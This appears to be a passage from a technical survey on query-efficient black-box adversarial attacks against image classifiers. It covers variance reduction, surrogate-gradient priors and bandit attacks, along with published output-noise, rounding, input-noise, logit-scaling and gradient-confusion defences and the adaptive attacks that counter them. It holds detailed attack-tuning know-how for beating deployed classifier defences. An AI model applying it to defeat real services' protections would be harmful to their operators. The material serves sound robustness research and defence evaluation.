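Some attacks look for a universal perturbation, a single change that fools the classifier on many images. The loss is then an average over n images, so evaluating it once takes n queries. To save queries, the attacker can use a random batch of b images in each step. The gradient estimate then also varies with the choice of images, and averaging more directions on the same batch doesn't reduce this variation.

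The choice of images also affects the baseline. Suppose the loss is 2 on one image and 5 on another, and the attacker subtracts the overall average of 3.5 from both. Each loss then differs from the baseline by 1.5. With d = 3,072 and σ = 0.01, this adds 69 million to the variance of one query's contribution, whereas directional noise adds 3,073 for a gradient of length 1. Each image therefore needs its own baseline, or two queries whose difference cancels the image's loss level.

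Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2018), in *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization*, tried to reduce the noise from the choice of images with a control variate. They adapted SVRG, a method for models whose gradients are available. From time to time, SVRG computes the gradient over all n images at a reference point x̂. In the steps that follow, it uses

(batch gradient at x) − (batch gradient at x̂) + (full gradient at x̂).

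The batch gradient at x̂ is the control variate, and its mean is the full gradient at x̂. If x is close to x̂, an unusual batch distorts the batch gradients at x and x̂ in nearly the same way, so most of the distortion cancels.

Their version, ZO-SVRG, replaces all three gradients with estimates from queries. After T steps, their bound on the average squared length of the gradient is of order

d/T + 1/b.

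The comparable bound for ZO-SGD, which uses no control variate, is √(d/T). ZO-SVRG has the better dependence on T, but its 1/b term doesn't shrink with more steps. This term comes from directional noise in the gradients of individual images, which can be large even where the average gradient is zero. For 784-pixel MNIST images and a batch of five, the 1/b term dominates after 3,920 steps if all the constants are 1. Averaging q directions per image reduces the term to 1/(b·min{d, q}). Using all n images in every step removes it, but then the control variate has no batch noise to cancel. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the dependence on T and b is the best possible.

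In the attack on ten MNIST images, ZO-SVRG needed about 30, 77 and 380 times as many queries as ZO-SGD, with 10, 20 and 30 directions per image respectively, to reduce the loss to about 7, which was close to the lowest that ZO-SGD reached. After ten million queries, however, ZO-SVRG had a loss of 4.81, compared with 6.74 for ZO-SGD. With 30 directions, it also found a smaller perturbation, with an L2 norm of 3.67 compared with 5.22. The control variate therefore helped when the attacker had a very large query budget and wanted a small perturbation, but it was a poor choice for succeeding quickly.

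Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell conducting materials from insulators using 145 chemical features. After 7.3 million queries, the test error was 12.6% for ZO-SGD and 11.2% for ZO-SVRG with one direction per data point. It rose to 15.3% when ZO-SVRG averaged several directions and to 20.7% when it estimated each entry of the gradient separately. These more accurate estimates used more queries per step, which left too few steps within the query budget.

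More recent work changes how the attacker pairs images with directions. *Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization with Direction Aggregation and Variance Reduction* (Dang and Li, 2026) studies several clients that optimise a shared input without pooling their data. Each client either tests every direction on the same batch or draws a new data point for each direction. Let P be the number of two-query differences per estimate. Ignoring constants, testing P/B directions on the same B data points gives an error of 1/B + dB/P, which is 2√(d/P) at the best B. Drawing a new data point for each direction gives d/P. With d = 3,072 and P = 307,200, the error is 0.2 for the shared batch and 0.01 for new data points.

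This twentyfold gain requires a budget far larger than most attacks have. With P = 50, the best shared batch is a single image, and its error is 62.4, compared with 61.4 for independent pairs. Dang and Li make their comparison only for P above about 40d, which for a CIFAR-10 image means about 246,000 queries per estimate. Independent pairs are still a sensible default because they use no more queries, but they help little with a small budget, where nearly all the noise comes from the directions.

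Yuan, de Vazelhes and colleagues (2024), in *New Insight of Variance Reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding*, apply an SVRG-like control variate to the sparse problems described above. They store an earlier gradient estimate for each data point, subtract it from the new estimate for that point, and add back the average of all the stored estimates. Unlike the earlier method's convergence proof, theirs doesn't need a minimum number of directions per step. For a solution with ten nonzero entries among 3,072, the earlier minimum is about 5,400 directions even if the loss curves equally in every direction, which is more than the attacker would need to measure each entry of the gradient separately. Using fewer directions in the new method still adds noise, which enters the error bound multiplied by the square of the step size, so the attacker has to take shorter steps.

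## Control variates that use a guessed gradient

A perfect baseline leaves the directional term, which is (d + 1)‖a‖²/N for a linear loss with gradient a. An attacker who has a guess v at the gradient can reduce this term with a control variate that depends on the random direction u.

### Subtracting the predicted slope

If v were the true gradient, the slope along u would be v·u and the query would contribute (v·u)u. The attacker can compute this vector without querying the model. Its mean is exactly v. Subtracting it from each contribution and adding v back gives

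g = v + (1/N) Σ [(f(x + σuᵢ) − b)/σ − v·uᵢ] uᵢ.

This estimate stays unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed loss whatever the loss and however bad the guess, as long as v doesn't depend on the directions it multiplies. For a linear loss with a perfect baseline, the bracket equals (a − v)·uᵢ. The queries then measure only the error in the guess, and the variance is

(d + 1)‖a − v‖²/N.

In code, the attacker subtracts σ(v·u) from each loss, computes the usual leave-one-out baseline from the adjusted losses, and adds v to the resulting gradient estimate.

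In the three-query example, f = 5 + 3x₁ − x₂, σ = 0.1 and the true gradient is (3, −1). Suppose that the attacker guesses v = (2, 0) and uses 5 as the baseline:

| Direction u | Loss − 5 | Predicted change, σ(v·u) | Remainder | Remainder × u/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | (0, −1) |
| (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The average of the last column is (0.33, −0.33), and adding v gives (2.33, −0.33). The error is 0.9, compared with 1.9 for the baseline alone, and both components now have the correct sign.

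The variance depends on the length of the guess as well as its direction. If the guess v has cosine ρ with the gradient a, its best length is ρ‖a‖, which reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²) times its value without the control. A guess longer than 2ρ‖a‖ increases the variance. With ρ = 0.3, a guess as long as the gradient makes the variance 40% larger. The best length is the slope along the guessed direction, so an attacker who already knows f(x) can measure it with one more query. If that query leaves 49 directions to sample instead of 50, the control reduces the variance overall only when ρ exceeds 0.14.

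An attacker could also scale each entry of the guess separately. *Multifidelity variational inference for derivative-free PDE-constrained inverse problems* (2026) describes this option for estimating the same kind of gradient when each function value requires a computationally intensive physical simulation. For an image, the attacker would have to fit thousands of coefficients to a few dozen query results, so using a single measured length for the whole guess is safer.

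### Control or direction to follow

If ρ = 0.3 in 3,072 dimensions, using the guess as a control variate removes 9% of the variance. Following the guess directly gives an alignment of 0.3, which would take about 304 random directions to match. The next table compares these two uses for other guesses when the attacker queries 50 directions per step. Without a guess, those 50 directions give an alignment of 0.127.

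| Cosine of the guess, ρ | Variance removed | Alignment with the guess as a control | Alignment with a scaled-down correction | Directions needed to match the guess alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.127 | 0.161 | 31 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.133 | 0.323 | 304 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.146 | 0.512 | 1,024 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.281 | 0.902 | 13,101 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.671 | 0.990 | 151,349 |

At ρ = 0.3, an attacker who ignores the queries and moves along the guess has an alignment of 0.3. Combining the guess with 50 queries in the unbiased way lowers the alignment to 0.133, because the guess at its best length is only 0.3 times as long as the gradient, while the noise in the correction is about 7.5 times as long as the gradient. The guess alone is better aligned than the controlled estimate whenever ρ exceeds √(N/(d + 1)), which is 0.128 here, almost exactly the alignment of the queries alone.

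The fourth column shows a compromise in which the attacker multiplies the correction, the sum over queries in the formula for g, by a factor s before adding it to v. Setting s = 1 gives the unbiased control variate, while s = 0 ignores the queries. Alignment is best at s = N/(N + d + 1), which is 0.016 in this example. The estimate is then biased towards the guess, but better aligned than either the guess or the queries alone.

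For a single step, alignment is the better measure. At the best step size, the guaranteed decrease in the loss is proportional to the squared alignment. Using the guess as a control raises that decrease by 10%, while following the guess multiplies it by 5.6. Even a mediocre direction can fool a classifier. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) reports that a single step of 0.05 per pixel, with a randomly chosen 20% of the signs set correctly and the rest set at random, fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

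Unbiasedness matters more over many steps. If the loss is linear, errors from newly sampled directions average out, so after about six steps of 50 queries each, the total perturbation is as well aligned with the gradient as a guess with ρ = 0.3. Its alignment keeps improving with more steps, while the guess stays at 0.3. If the loss is curved, an attacker who keeps following the guess eventually reaches a point where the loss stops falling in that direction, and the guess's cosine with the gradient is zero. A guess is therefore most useful early in an attack or when the query budget is small.

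### Guesses from a surrogate model

An attacker can train or download a classifier similar to the target, called a surrogate, and compute its gradient by backpropagation. Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, which suggests that the surrogate's gradient partly resembles the target's.

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, use this gradient to choose the directions to query. Let v now have length one. Each direction is

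u = √λ v + √(1 − λ) w,

where w is a random unit vector perpendicular to v and λ is the share of the squared length that lies along the guess. The attacker measures the slope along each u and averages slope times direction, as in a forward difference. When λ = 1/d, the guess gets no more weight than any other direction. A larger λ biases the estimate. With 3,072 inputs, 50 directions and a cosine of 0.1, the best λ is 0.0145, and the average estimate then gives the guessed direction about 45 times as much weight as any perpendicular one.

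Their formula sets λ to 1 when

ρ² ≥ (2N − 1)/(d + 2N − 2),

in which case the attack follows the surrogate's gradient and skips the 50 queries. The threshold is a cosine of 0.18 for a CIFAR-10 image and only 0.019 for an Inception-v3 image. As a control variate, a guess with a cosine of 0.019 would remove less than 0.04% of the variance.

The attacker has to estimate ρ. One query measures the slope along v. To estimate the length of the gradient, Cheng and colleagues measure slopes along ten random unit directions, average the squared slopes, multiply by d and take the square root. They repeat these ten queries only every tenth step. On a linear loss, the estimate of the length is typically off by about 22%, however large d is, because a single number is much easier to estimate than a direction.

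They tested the method with untargeted L2 attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using the network ResNet-152 as the surrogate and allowing at most 10,000 queries per image. These are the average numbers of queries in successful attacks:

| Model under attack | Uniform directions | λ fixed at 0.05 | λ from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 | 1,021 | 745 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 624 | 331 |
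| ResNet-50 | 673 | 511 | 265 |

Success rates were almost the same in all three columns, from 97.7% to 99.8%. The saving was largest for ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate, and smallest for Inception-v3. The shared family can't fully explain the saving, because it was nearly as large for VGG-16, which has a different design. Testers should expect a smaller saving when their surrogate has little in common with the target.

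Cheng and colleagues also found that the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the true one fell as the attack went on. The best λ fell with it, so a fixed λ did worse than the formula. The benefit of the surrogate also varied with the defence. The surrogate raised the success rate from 19.5% to 60.4% against a defence that randomly transforms each input, but only from 50.3% to 51.4% against one that removes noise from images.

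*Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior* (Dong, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by the same group, adds a second method, a weighted average of the surrogate's gradient and an ordinary query estimate. This is close to the scaled-down correction above. In the example with ρ = 0.3 and 50 directions, the best weights give an alignment of about 0.32, while the biased directions do no better than the guess's own 0.3, but the average needs all 50 queries for that small gain.

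Dong and colleagues also combine several surrogates by projecting onto the space their gradients span. If four guesses were perpendicular and each had a cosine of 0.3 with the true gradient, the best combination would have a cosine of 0.6. Gradients of similar networks overlap, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Guesses from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels

An attacker without a surrogate can guess the gradient from earlier steps of the attack. Ilyas and colleagues measured the true gradients along the path of the earlier antithetic-pair attack, which these papers call NES, and found that successive gradients typically had a cosine of about 0.9. A control variate built from a guess with that cosine to the true gradient would remove 81% of the variance.

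But the attacker has only an estimate of the previous gradient. With 50 directions in 3,072 dimensions, that estimate has an alignment of 0.127 with the previous gradient and therefore about 0.11 with the current one. Used as a control variate, it removes 1.3% of the variance.

Carrying information over many steps helps more. Suppose each new gradient has a cosine of 0.9 with the last, and the changes are in unrelated directions. If the attacker uses the scaled-down correction at every step, with the last estimate as the new guess, the alignment settles at about 0.28. Reaching that alignment without a carried-over guess would take 263 fresh directions per step. If the attacker instead used the same guess as an unbiased control, it would remove only about 6% of the variance.

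The attack in *Prior Convictions* follows its carried-over guess. It treats the choice of direction as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks an action and learns only the loss from that action. In the L2 version, each step goes as follows:

1. Move the image a fixed distance along the current guess v.
2. Draw a random direction u and query the model at x + ε(v + δu) and x + ε(v − δu), where ε and δ are small.
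3. Multiply u by the scaled difference between the two losses and add the result to v.

If the loss is linear, v's contribution cancels in the difference between the losses. The update is then an ordinary antithetic estimate from a single direction, no less noisy than it would be without the guess. The benefit comes from v, which is a running sum of these estimates. The sum lags when the gradient changes, as Qiu and colleagues' buffer of old queries does.

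The attack also relies on the guess that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. Ilyas and colleagues averaged true gradients over square tiles and found that the result had a fairly high cosine with the original, even for large tiles. They therefore search only over perturbations that are constant within each tile, which reduces the number of dimensions. For a 299 × 299 image, Cheng and colleagues use a 50 × 50 grid in each colour, so d falls from 268,203 to 7,500. With 50 directions, this improves the alignment if the tiled perturbations can represent at least 2.8% of the gradient's squared length. However, the estimate is permanently biased because it can't contain detail finer than a tile.

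Of these two guesses, the tiles have the stronger evidence behind them. *Prior Convictions* reports these results for Inception-v3 with at most 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Failure rate, L-infinity | Failure rate, L2 | Queries where NES succeeded, L-infinity | Queries where NES succeeded, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 34.4% | 1,735 | 2,938 |
| Carried-over guess | 11.6% | 30.4% | 1,214 | 2,421 |
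| Carried-over guess and tiles | 4.6% | 15.5% | 703 | 999 |

In the L2 comparison by Cheng and colleagues, the carried-over guess alone failed on 7.6% of images, compared with 4.5% for NES, although its successful attacks used 9% fewer queries. Adding tiles reduced the failure rate to 2.8% and the average number of queries to 874, about half of the 1,718 for NES.

### Learned and structured controls

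A linear guess is the simplest case of a broader construction. Let c be any differentiable function that the attacker can evaluate without querying the model. The contribution of one query becomes

[f(x + σu) − c(x + σu)] u/σ + ∇c(x + σu).

The averages of c(x + σu)u/σ and ∇c(x + σu) both equal the gradient of the smoothed version of c, so the term the attacker subtracts and the term they add back cancel on average for any c. If c(y) = v·y, the formula reduces to the linear control. If c is the surrogate's loss, the control also accounts for the surrogate's curvature, without extra queries.

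Grathwohl and colleagues make c a neural network and train it during the main optimisation. Because c doesn't affect the mean of the estimate, training the network to shrink the estimate's squared length reduces the variance. RELAX, their method for discrete random choices, evaluates c on a smooth version of those choices because a discrete choice has no useful derivative.

Training c requires no extra queries, but it can't add information that the attacker's existing queries lack. A control trained only on 50 measured slopes in 3,072 dimensions can therefore remove on average at most 50/3,072, or 1.6%, of the directional variance. A learned control could remove more if it were also trained on other images or models, but it would then resemble a surrogate.

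More accurate predictions don't always minimize variance. Zhao, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Control Variates for Learning with Black-Box Feedback*, study models that make a series of discrete choices and then receive a single loss. The usual learned control variate predicts the expected loss given the choices so far. Zhao et al. show that even an exact prediction can leave avoidable variance when several choices share the same parameters.

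Their example has two coin flips, b₁ and b₂, each equal to 1 with probability ½. One shared parameter sets both probabilities, and the loss is b₁b₂. The true gradient is ¼, and the plain score-function estimate has variance 3/16. Using the exact expected loss as the prediction for each flip reduces the variance to 3/64. Adding ¼ to the first prediction and b₁/2 to the second makes the predictions wrong but reduces the variance to zero, because the errors from the two flips cancel.

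This correction would do little for the attacks considered here, because each input entry has its own coordinate in the centre x, so the random displacements don't share parameters in this way. It could matter to an attacker who trains a network to generate discrete changes. The zero variance in the example also depends on knowing how each choice changes the expected gradient, which is part of what the attacker wants to find out in a real problem. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the best correction of a form they can compute from the network's own gradients.

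Tang and colleagues use the structure of reinforcement learning to build a control. They take a simplified objective that gives less weight to later rewards and estimate its gradient in two ways, from perturbed parameters alone and by backpropagation through the agent's policy. The estimates have the same mean, so their difference has mean zero and can serve as the control. This method beat the plain estimator on all 16 of their tasks and the other variance-reduction methods on 10.

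An attacker with only query access can't use this method, because it needs backpropagation through the policy. Its guarantee also concerns noise from the policy's own randomness rather than from the choice of perturbation direction. In the paper's one-step example with a linear reward, the policy adds randomness to each action. When this randomness is as large as the parameter perturbations, the plain estimator's variance is proportional to 2d + 1, and the bound for the controlled estimator is d + 3. The guaranteed reduction is therefore nearly all of the noise from the random policy, and the directional term remains. A classifier that returns exact answers has no policy noise to remove, so the bound guarantees no reduction for it.

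There is also reason to be cautious about reported gains from learned controls. In a 2018 study of controls that depend on the agent's actions, Tucker and colleagues found little practical advantage over simpler baselines. They suggested that implementation details may explain some of the published gains. Both Tang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues cite this study.

These methods differ in whether they preserve the mean of the estimate:

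| Method | Source of the guess | Unbiased for the smoothed gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear control, (v·u)u | Any guess fixed before sampling | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Surrogate model | No, unless λ = 1/d |
| Dong and colleagues, weighted average | Surrogate model | No, unless the surrogate gets no weight |
| Bandit attack | Earlier steps and tiles | No |
| RELAX | Function trained on earlier samples | Yes |
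| Zhao and colleagues | Fitted loss prediction with a correction | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | Second estimate of a simplified objective | Yes, for a fixed coefficient |

All the biased methods in the table come from papers on adversarial attacks. Accepting bias makes sense for an attacker who needs a good direction within a few hundred queries. A method is also biased if it replaces the model's answers entirely with a learned prediction, instead of subtracting the prediction and adding it back. Zhao and colleagues distinguish their own method from this approach for that reason.

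### When a control costs more than it saves

Even an unbiased control can slow optimisation if it uses evaluations that the optimiser could have used for more steps. *Gradient Prediction with Control Variates in the Cheap-Forward Regime* (2025), which uses approximate gradients that take little computation as a control in ordinary training, counts the method as a success only if it reaches a target loss with less total computation. The same test for a query attack would count all queries up to success, including those used to measure the guess.

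Kaya and Hashemi tested an additional control variate of this kind on language-model weights. As in SVRG, they subtract a gradient estimate at a reference point from earlier in training and add back a stored estimate of the gradient there, averaged over B antithetic pairs. The subtracted estimate uses the same random direction and data as the estimate at the current point, and the combined estimate stays unbiased.

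Each direction now takes four evaluations instead of two, and the reference estimate takes 2B more. These extra evaluations may not be worthwhile. With a linear loss, the gradient is the same at both points, so the two results for each direction cancel exactly and the update is the stored estimate, with variance (d + 1)‖a‖²/B. The control moves the directional noise into the reference estimate without removing it. Every step repeats the same error until the next refresh, so averaging over those steps doesn't reduce it.

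They compared this control with plain EGGROLL on two models and two tasks, with five paired runs each. The differences below are the improvement from the control, so negative values favour the plain method:

| Model | Task | Improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Next-word prediction loss | −0.016 | −0.049 to 0.017 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | School mathematics, percentage points | −6.17 | −17.43 to 5.08 |
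| Qwen3-1.7B | Next-word prediction loss | −0.020 | −0.032 to −0.007 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | School mathematics, percentage points | −1.25 | −2.98 to 0.48 |

The plain method does better in all four averages, but only one interval excludes zero. The results therefore give no sign of a benefit from the control, though they don't show that it does harm in general. The failure is unsurprising given the number of dimensions. In a model with 600 million weights, an average over 128 directions has an alignment of about 0.0005 with the gradient. Used as a linear guess, it could remove only about 0.00002% of the directional variance.

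## Noisy, rounded and label-only answers

The variance formulas so far assume that the model returns exact losses. A real service may add noise to its answers, round them or return only a class label. Noise adds a third term to the variance, after the offset and directional terms, and no baseline removes it.

### What independent noise adds

Suppose each answer contains a random error ε with mean zero and variance s², drawn anew for every query, even a repeated one. One query then contributes (h + ε − b)u/σ. The error is independent of the direction u and of anything the attacker could use as a baseline, so it adds ds²/σ² to the second moment for every choice of b. Its effect on a step of Q queries depends on how the attacker combines the answers.

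**Centre value.** The attacker queries the centre once and subtracts that answer, error included, from the other Q − 1. Each difference contains two errors, with a combined variance of 2s². Averaging over Q − 1 independent directions leaves

2ds²/((Q − 1)σ²).

**Leave-one-out.** Each direction is multiplied by (εᵢ − ε̄)/((Q − 1)σ), where ε̄ is the average error. The squared deviations add up to (Q − 1)s² on average, and each direction has a squared length of about d, which gives

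ds²/((Q − 1)σ²).

**Antithetic pairs.** Half the difference of two errors has variance s²/2, and Q queries make Q/2 pairs, so the noise adds

ds²/(Qσ²).

For the linear CIFAR-10 example, with σ = 0.01, a gradient of length 1 and 30 queries, the total variances are:

| Option | Exact answers | s = 0.01 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre value | 106 | 318 | 5,403 |
| Leave-one-out | 106 | 212 | 2,754 |
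| Antithetic pairs | 205 | 307 | 2,765 |

Noise starts to matter when s is comparable to σ‖a‖, the spread of the true losses in the cloud, which is 0.01 here. Noise with s = 0.01 doubles the leave-one-out variance, and noise with s = 0.05 multiplies it by 26.

Without noise, the centre value and leave-one-out work equally well as baselines, but with noise leave-one-out is better. An attacker could query the centre several times and average the answers, but this leaves fewer queries for sampling directions. With 30 queries, the noise term is smallest when five are spent at the centre, and even then it is 39% larger than with leave-one-out. Antithetic pairs catch up with leave-one-out as the noise grows, because the two ends of a pair are twice as far apart as the centre and a single query. The earlier test for choosing between antithetic pairs and leave-one-out still works, because noise adds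 equally to the even and odd parts of the loss.

A guessed gradient can't cancel the noise either. A guess with a cosine of 0.9 removes 81% of the directional variance, but at s = 0.05 that is only 3% of the total variance.

For a fixed number of queries, gradient estimation benefits more from new directions than from repeating queries and averaging the answers. If the attacker queries each point k times, the noise variance of each averaged answer falls by a factor of k, but so does the number of directions. The noise term stays the same and the directional term becomes k times larger. Repeating queries is worthwhile in random search, which accepts or rejects one proposal at a time and so benefits from a more reliable comparison.

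### Widening the search

The noise term is inversely proportional to σ². At s = 0.05, raising σ from 0.01 to 0.05 makes the noise term equal to the directional term, which reduces the leave-one-out variance from 26 times to twice its noiseless value. It also increases the smoothing bias, by a factor of 25 for the loss x³.

Berahas and colleagues' worst-case bound gave a best radius of √(ε/L), where ε was the largest possible error. Independent errors partly average out, so the attacker can use a smaller radius. Adding the square of their bias bound to the noise variance over N directions and minimising the sum gives

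σ = √(s/(L√N)).

For s = 0.01, L = 1 and N = 29, this is 0.043, while the worst-case formula gives 0.1 for an error of 0.01.

Curvature also adds variance at a larger radius. In the curved CIFAR-10 example, where every second derivative along an axis is 1, raising σ to 0.05 lowers the leave-one-out variance from about 2,770 to 619. With antithetic pairs, the variance at that radius is 307 because they cancel the effect of curvature. An attacker who widens the search to overcome noise may therefore also need to change the baseline.

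### Noise on the probabilities

The defence closest to this model adds independent Gaussian noise to every class probability. In *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, Aithal and Li (2021) derive a bound on the signal-to-noise ratio of an antithetic pair, which is 2K²σ²/s² in the notation used here, where K limits how fast the probabilities change with the input. Dividing the directional term by the noise term above gives the same expression, with the actual slope in place of K.

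Taking the logarithm magnifies this noise, turning an error of s in a probability p into an error of about s/p in the cross-entropy. For the bagel photograph, whose target class started with a probability of 0.000006, an error of one millionth changes the loss by about 0.17. Noise too small for ordinary users to notice can therefore prevent a targeted attack from estimating the gradient.

Aithal and Li tested this on ImageNet with the NES attack and a limit of a million queries. The attack's success rate was 100% without noise, 80% at s = 10⁻⁶, 20% at 10⁻⁴ and 2% at 0.01. They report almost no loss of accuracy up to s = 0.02. In these tests, they adjusted the noisy answer whenever the noise would have changed the winning class.

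The implementation replaces negative values with their absolute values, because probabilities can't be negative. This departs from the independent model and strengthens the defence, because the error no longer averages to zero. At s = 0.01, doubling a true probability from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the average answer only from 0.00802 to 0.00814, so averaging many answers removes the randomness but recovers very little of the change.

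### Rounding

Rounding produces the same error every time the attacker repeats a query. If the unrounded answers to the sampled queries spread over several rounding steps, the errors behave much like independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.29 steps. If all the answers round to the same value, any gradient estimate that subtracts a baseline computed from them is exactly zero.

Suppose the target's probability is 0.14 and the cross-entropy varies by 0.01 over the cloud, as in the linear example. Rounding to three decimals adds about 4% to the leave-one-out variance. With two decimals, there is a 99% chance that all 30 answers are 0.14, which leaves the attacker no slope to measure. Raising σ to 0.05 makes nearly half of the answers differ from 0.14, so the attacker can measure a slope again. Widening the search therefore helps against both rounding and noise, but the improvement is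 much more abrupt with rounding.

Aithal and Li conclude that rounding to two or more bits doesn't stop attacks, because it adds too little noise. In their tests, rounding to eight, four or two bits never lowered the success rate, and on CIFAR-10 one attack's rate rose from 97% to 100%. The two-bit result is hard to explain if the levels were evenly spaced. Two bits allow only four values, so most small changes in probability would disappear, and the attacker would get no signal from them however little noise the rounding added.

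### Random noise on the input

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add the noise before the classifier instead of after it. The model receives the attacker's input plus νv, where v is a fresh standard normal vector and ν sets the size of the noise. For a linear loss, the answer changes by ν(a·v), so the error has standard deviation s = ν‖a‖. Substituting this into the leave-one-out formula multiplies the noiseless variance by almost exactly

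1 + ν²/σ².

The length of the gradient cancels, so the factor depends only on the defender's radius, ν, and the attacker's radius, σ. With ν = 0.02, the factor is 401 at σ = 0.001, but only 5 at σ = 0.01 and 2 at σ = 0.02.

Qin and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different analysis. They study the forward difference with a fresh error in each answer, for which the linear calculation gives 1 + 2ν²/σ². Their bound on the number of queries grows as 1 + 2√2(ν/σ) + 2(ν/σ)², which is close to the linear result when ν/σ is large. Their CIFAR-10 experiments also support the conclusion, since the NES attack almost never failed when ν and σ were both 0.01. On ImageNet, however, widening the search by raising σ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

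The most useful measurements come from attackers who knew about the defence and tuned σ and the number of repeated queries. These are the failure rates at ν = 0.02:

| Model | Accuracy, undefended → defended | NES | Bandit attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 96.6% → 93.6% | 1% → 5% | 3% → 48% | 2% → 12% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.9% → 73.0% | 0% → 25% | 2% → 54% | 0% → 10% |

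Fine-tuning the classifier on noisy images let Qin and colleagues raise ν to 0.05. NES then failed on 52% of CIFAR-10 images, where the classifier's accuracy was 92.4%, and on 42% of ImageNet images, where it was 71.2%.

The results for repeated queries mostly agree with the argument for spending queries on new directions. On ImageNet, with σ fixed at 0.001 and a budget of 10,000 queries, querying each point ten times raised the failure rate of NES from 76.2% to 78.1%. It lowered the failure rate of Square Attack, which uses random search, from 35.3% to 17.1%. On CIFAR-10, repetition slightly lowered the failure rate of NES, from 48.4% to 44.3%. The test didn't include an attacker who spent the extra queries on new directions.

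Input noise doesn't fit the independent model because its effect on the answer depends on the loss around the queried point. The effect is weak where the loss is flat, and where the loss is curved its size can vary with the attacker's direction. Input noise also changes the average answer, so an attacker who repeats a query indefinitely learns the loss smoothed with radius ν. Qin and colleagues infer from a second bound that averaging can help only to a limited extent, because one term, of order ν⁴/σ², remains even with infinitely many repeats. That term comes from the proof, since infinite repetition removes the randomness and gives the attacker exact values of the smoothed loss.

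### Random logit scaling

A classifier produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits by a random positive number m, with a new m drawn for each query. This preserves the order of the classes, so accuracy doesn't fall.

The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so an attacker who uses the logarithmic margin h receives mh. If m is uniform between 0.5 and 10, its standard deviation is 52% of its mean, so the noise is about half as large as the margin. In the linear example, the noise multiplies the leave-one-out variance by about 10,900 at a margin of 2, by 1.5 at a margin of 0.01 and by 1.3 at the decision boundary. This noise is strongest at the start of an attack and nearly disappears at the end, while independent noise would be equally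 strong throughout.

Because m multiplies every logit, the errors in the different class scores are also perfectly linked. If the top logit exceeds the second by 2 and the third by 5, the logarithms of the returned probabilities differ by 2m and 5m, and the ratio of these differences is 0.4 for any m. An attacker with exact probabilities for three classes could use such ratios as a loss and avoid the noise entirely. Dashtbani and colleagues' adaptive attack instead averages repeated answers. Ten queries per point raised Square Attack's success rate from 40% to 55% but used more queries in total.

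The ratio is available only if rounding preserves the probabilities. With m between 0.5 and 1,000 and a gap of 2 between the top logits, about 95% of answers would give the second class a probability too small for a standard 32-bit number. The attacker would see 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest, which gives no more information than a label. If the service returned the scaled logits instead, as the paper describes, the ratios would be available at any scale.

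Against attacks that didn't adapt, the narrower range lowered the success rate of NES from 99.5% to 79.4% on a CIFAR-10 network and from 99.3% to 57.8% on an ImageNet network. It also made the probabilities less reliable for users who depend on them. The calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose on average from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and to 4.5% with the wider one.

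### Gradient confusion

The defence of Javeri and colleagues alters the probabilities to give a misleading apparent gradient, without adding randomness. It calculates the changes for each query from how the logits depend on the input, and is designed to limit their total size. Repeating a query returns the same answer, so s is zero and averaging repeats does not help. Using more directions reduces the variance, but the estimate converges on the wrong gradient.

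On ten ImageNet images, the average angle between the apparent and true gradients ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many near 50°. These averages are all below 90°, so a small step along the apparent gradient still lowers the true loss, whereas the paper's argument that the defence slows gradient estimation relies on angles above 90°. When the number of queries is far below d, the attacker should need about 2.4 times as many queries for the same alignment at 50°, and about 105 times as many at 84.4°.

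The defence still worked well in experiments. Javeri and colleagues compared all three defences on a CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 1,000 queries and an L-infinity cap of 0.05. The last column gives the average sum of absolute changes to the probabilities, which they measured on ImageNet:

| Defence | Accuracy lost | Bandit attack succeeds | Square Attack succeeds | Change in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
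| None | – | 98.0% | 99.4% | – |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 1% | 41.5% | 80.5% | 0.11 |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0% | 25.1% | 47.3% | 0.33 |
| Gradient confusion | 0% | 28.1% | 30.7% | 0.58 |

Gradient confusion distorts the probabilities most. The average change exceeds the intended limit of 0.5, probably because the defence rescales the probabilities after applying that limit. The defence also solves an optimisation problem for every query, so Javeri and colleagues optimised only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities on ImageNet to keep the computation manageable.

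A fixed distortion can also be vulnerable once an attacker understands it. An earlier defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, reshapes the loss into a wave so that descending it leads to a false minimum. Dashtbani and colleagues countered it by reversing the search direction after every ten failed iterations. This raised the success rate of Square Attack from 45.8% to 81.4%, although successful attacks then took about 2,900 queries instead of 115.

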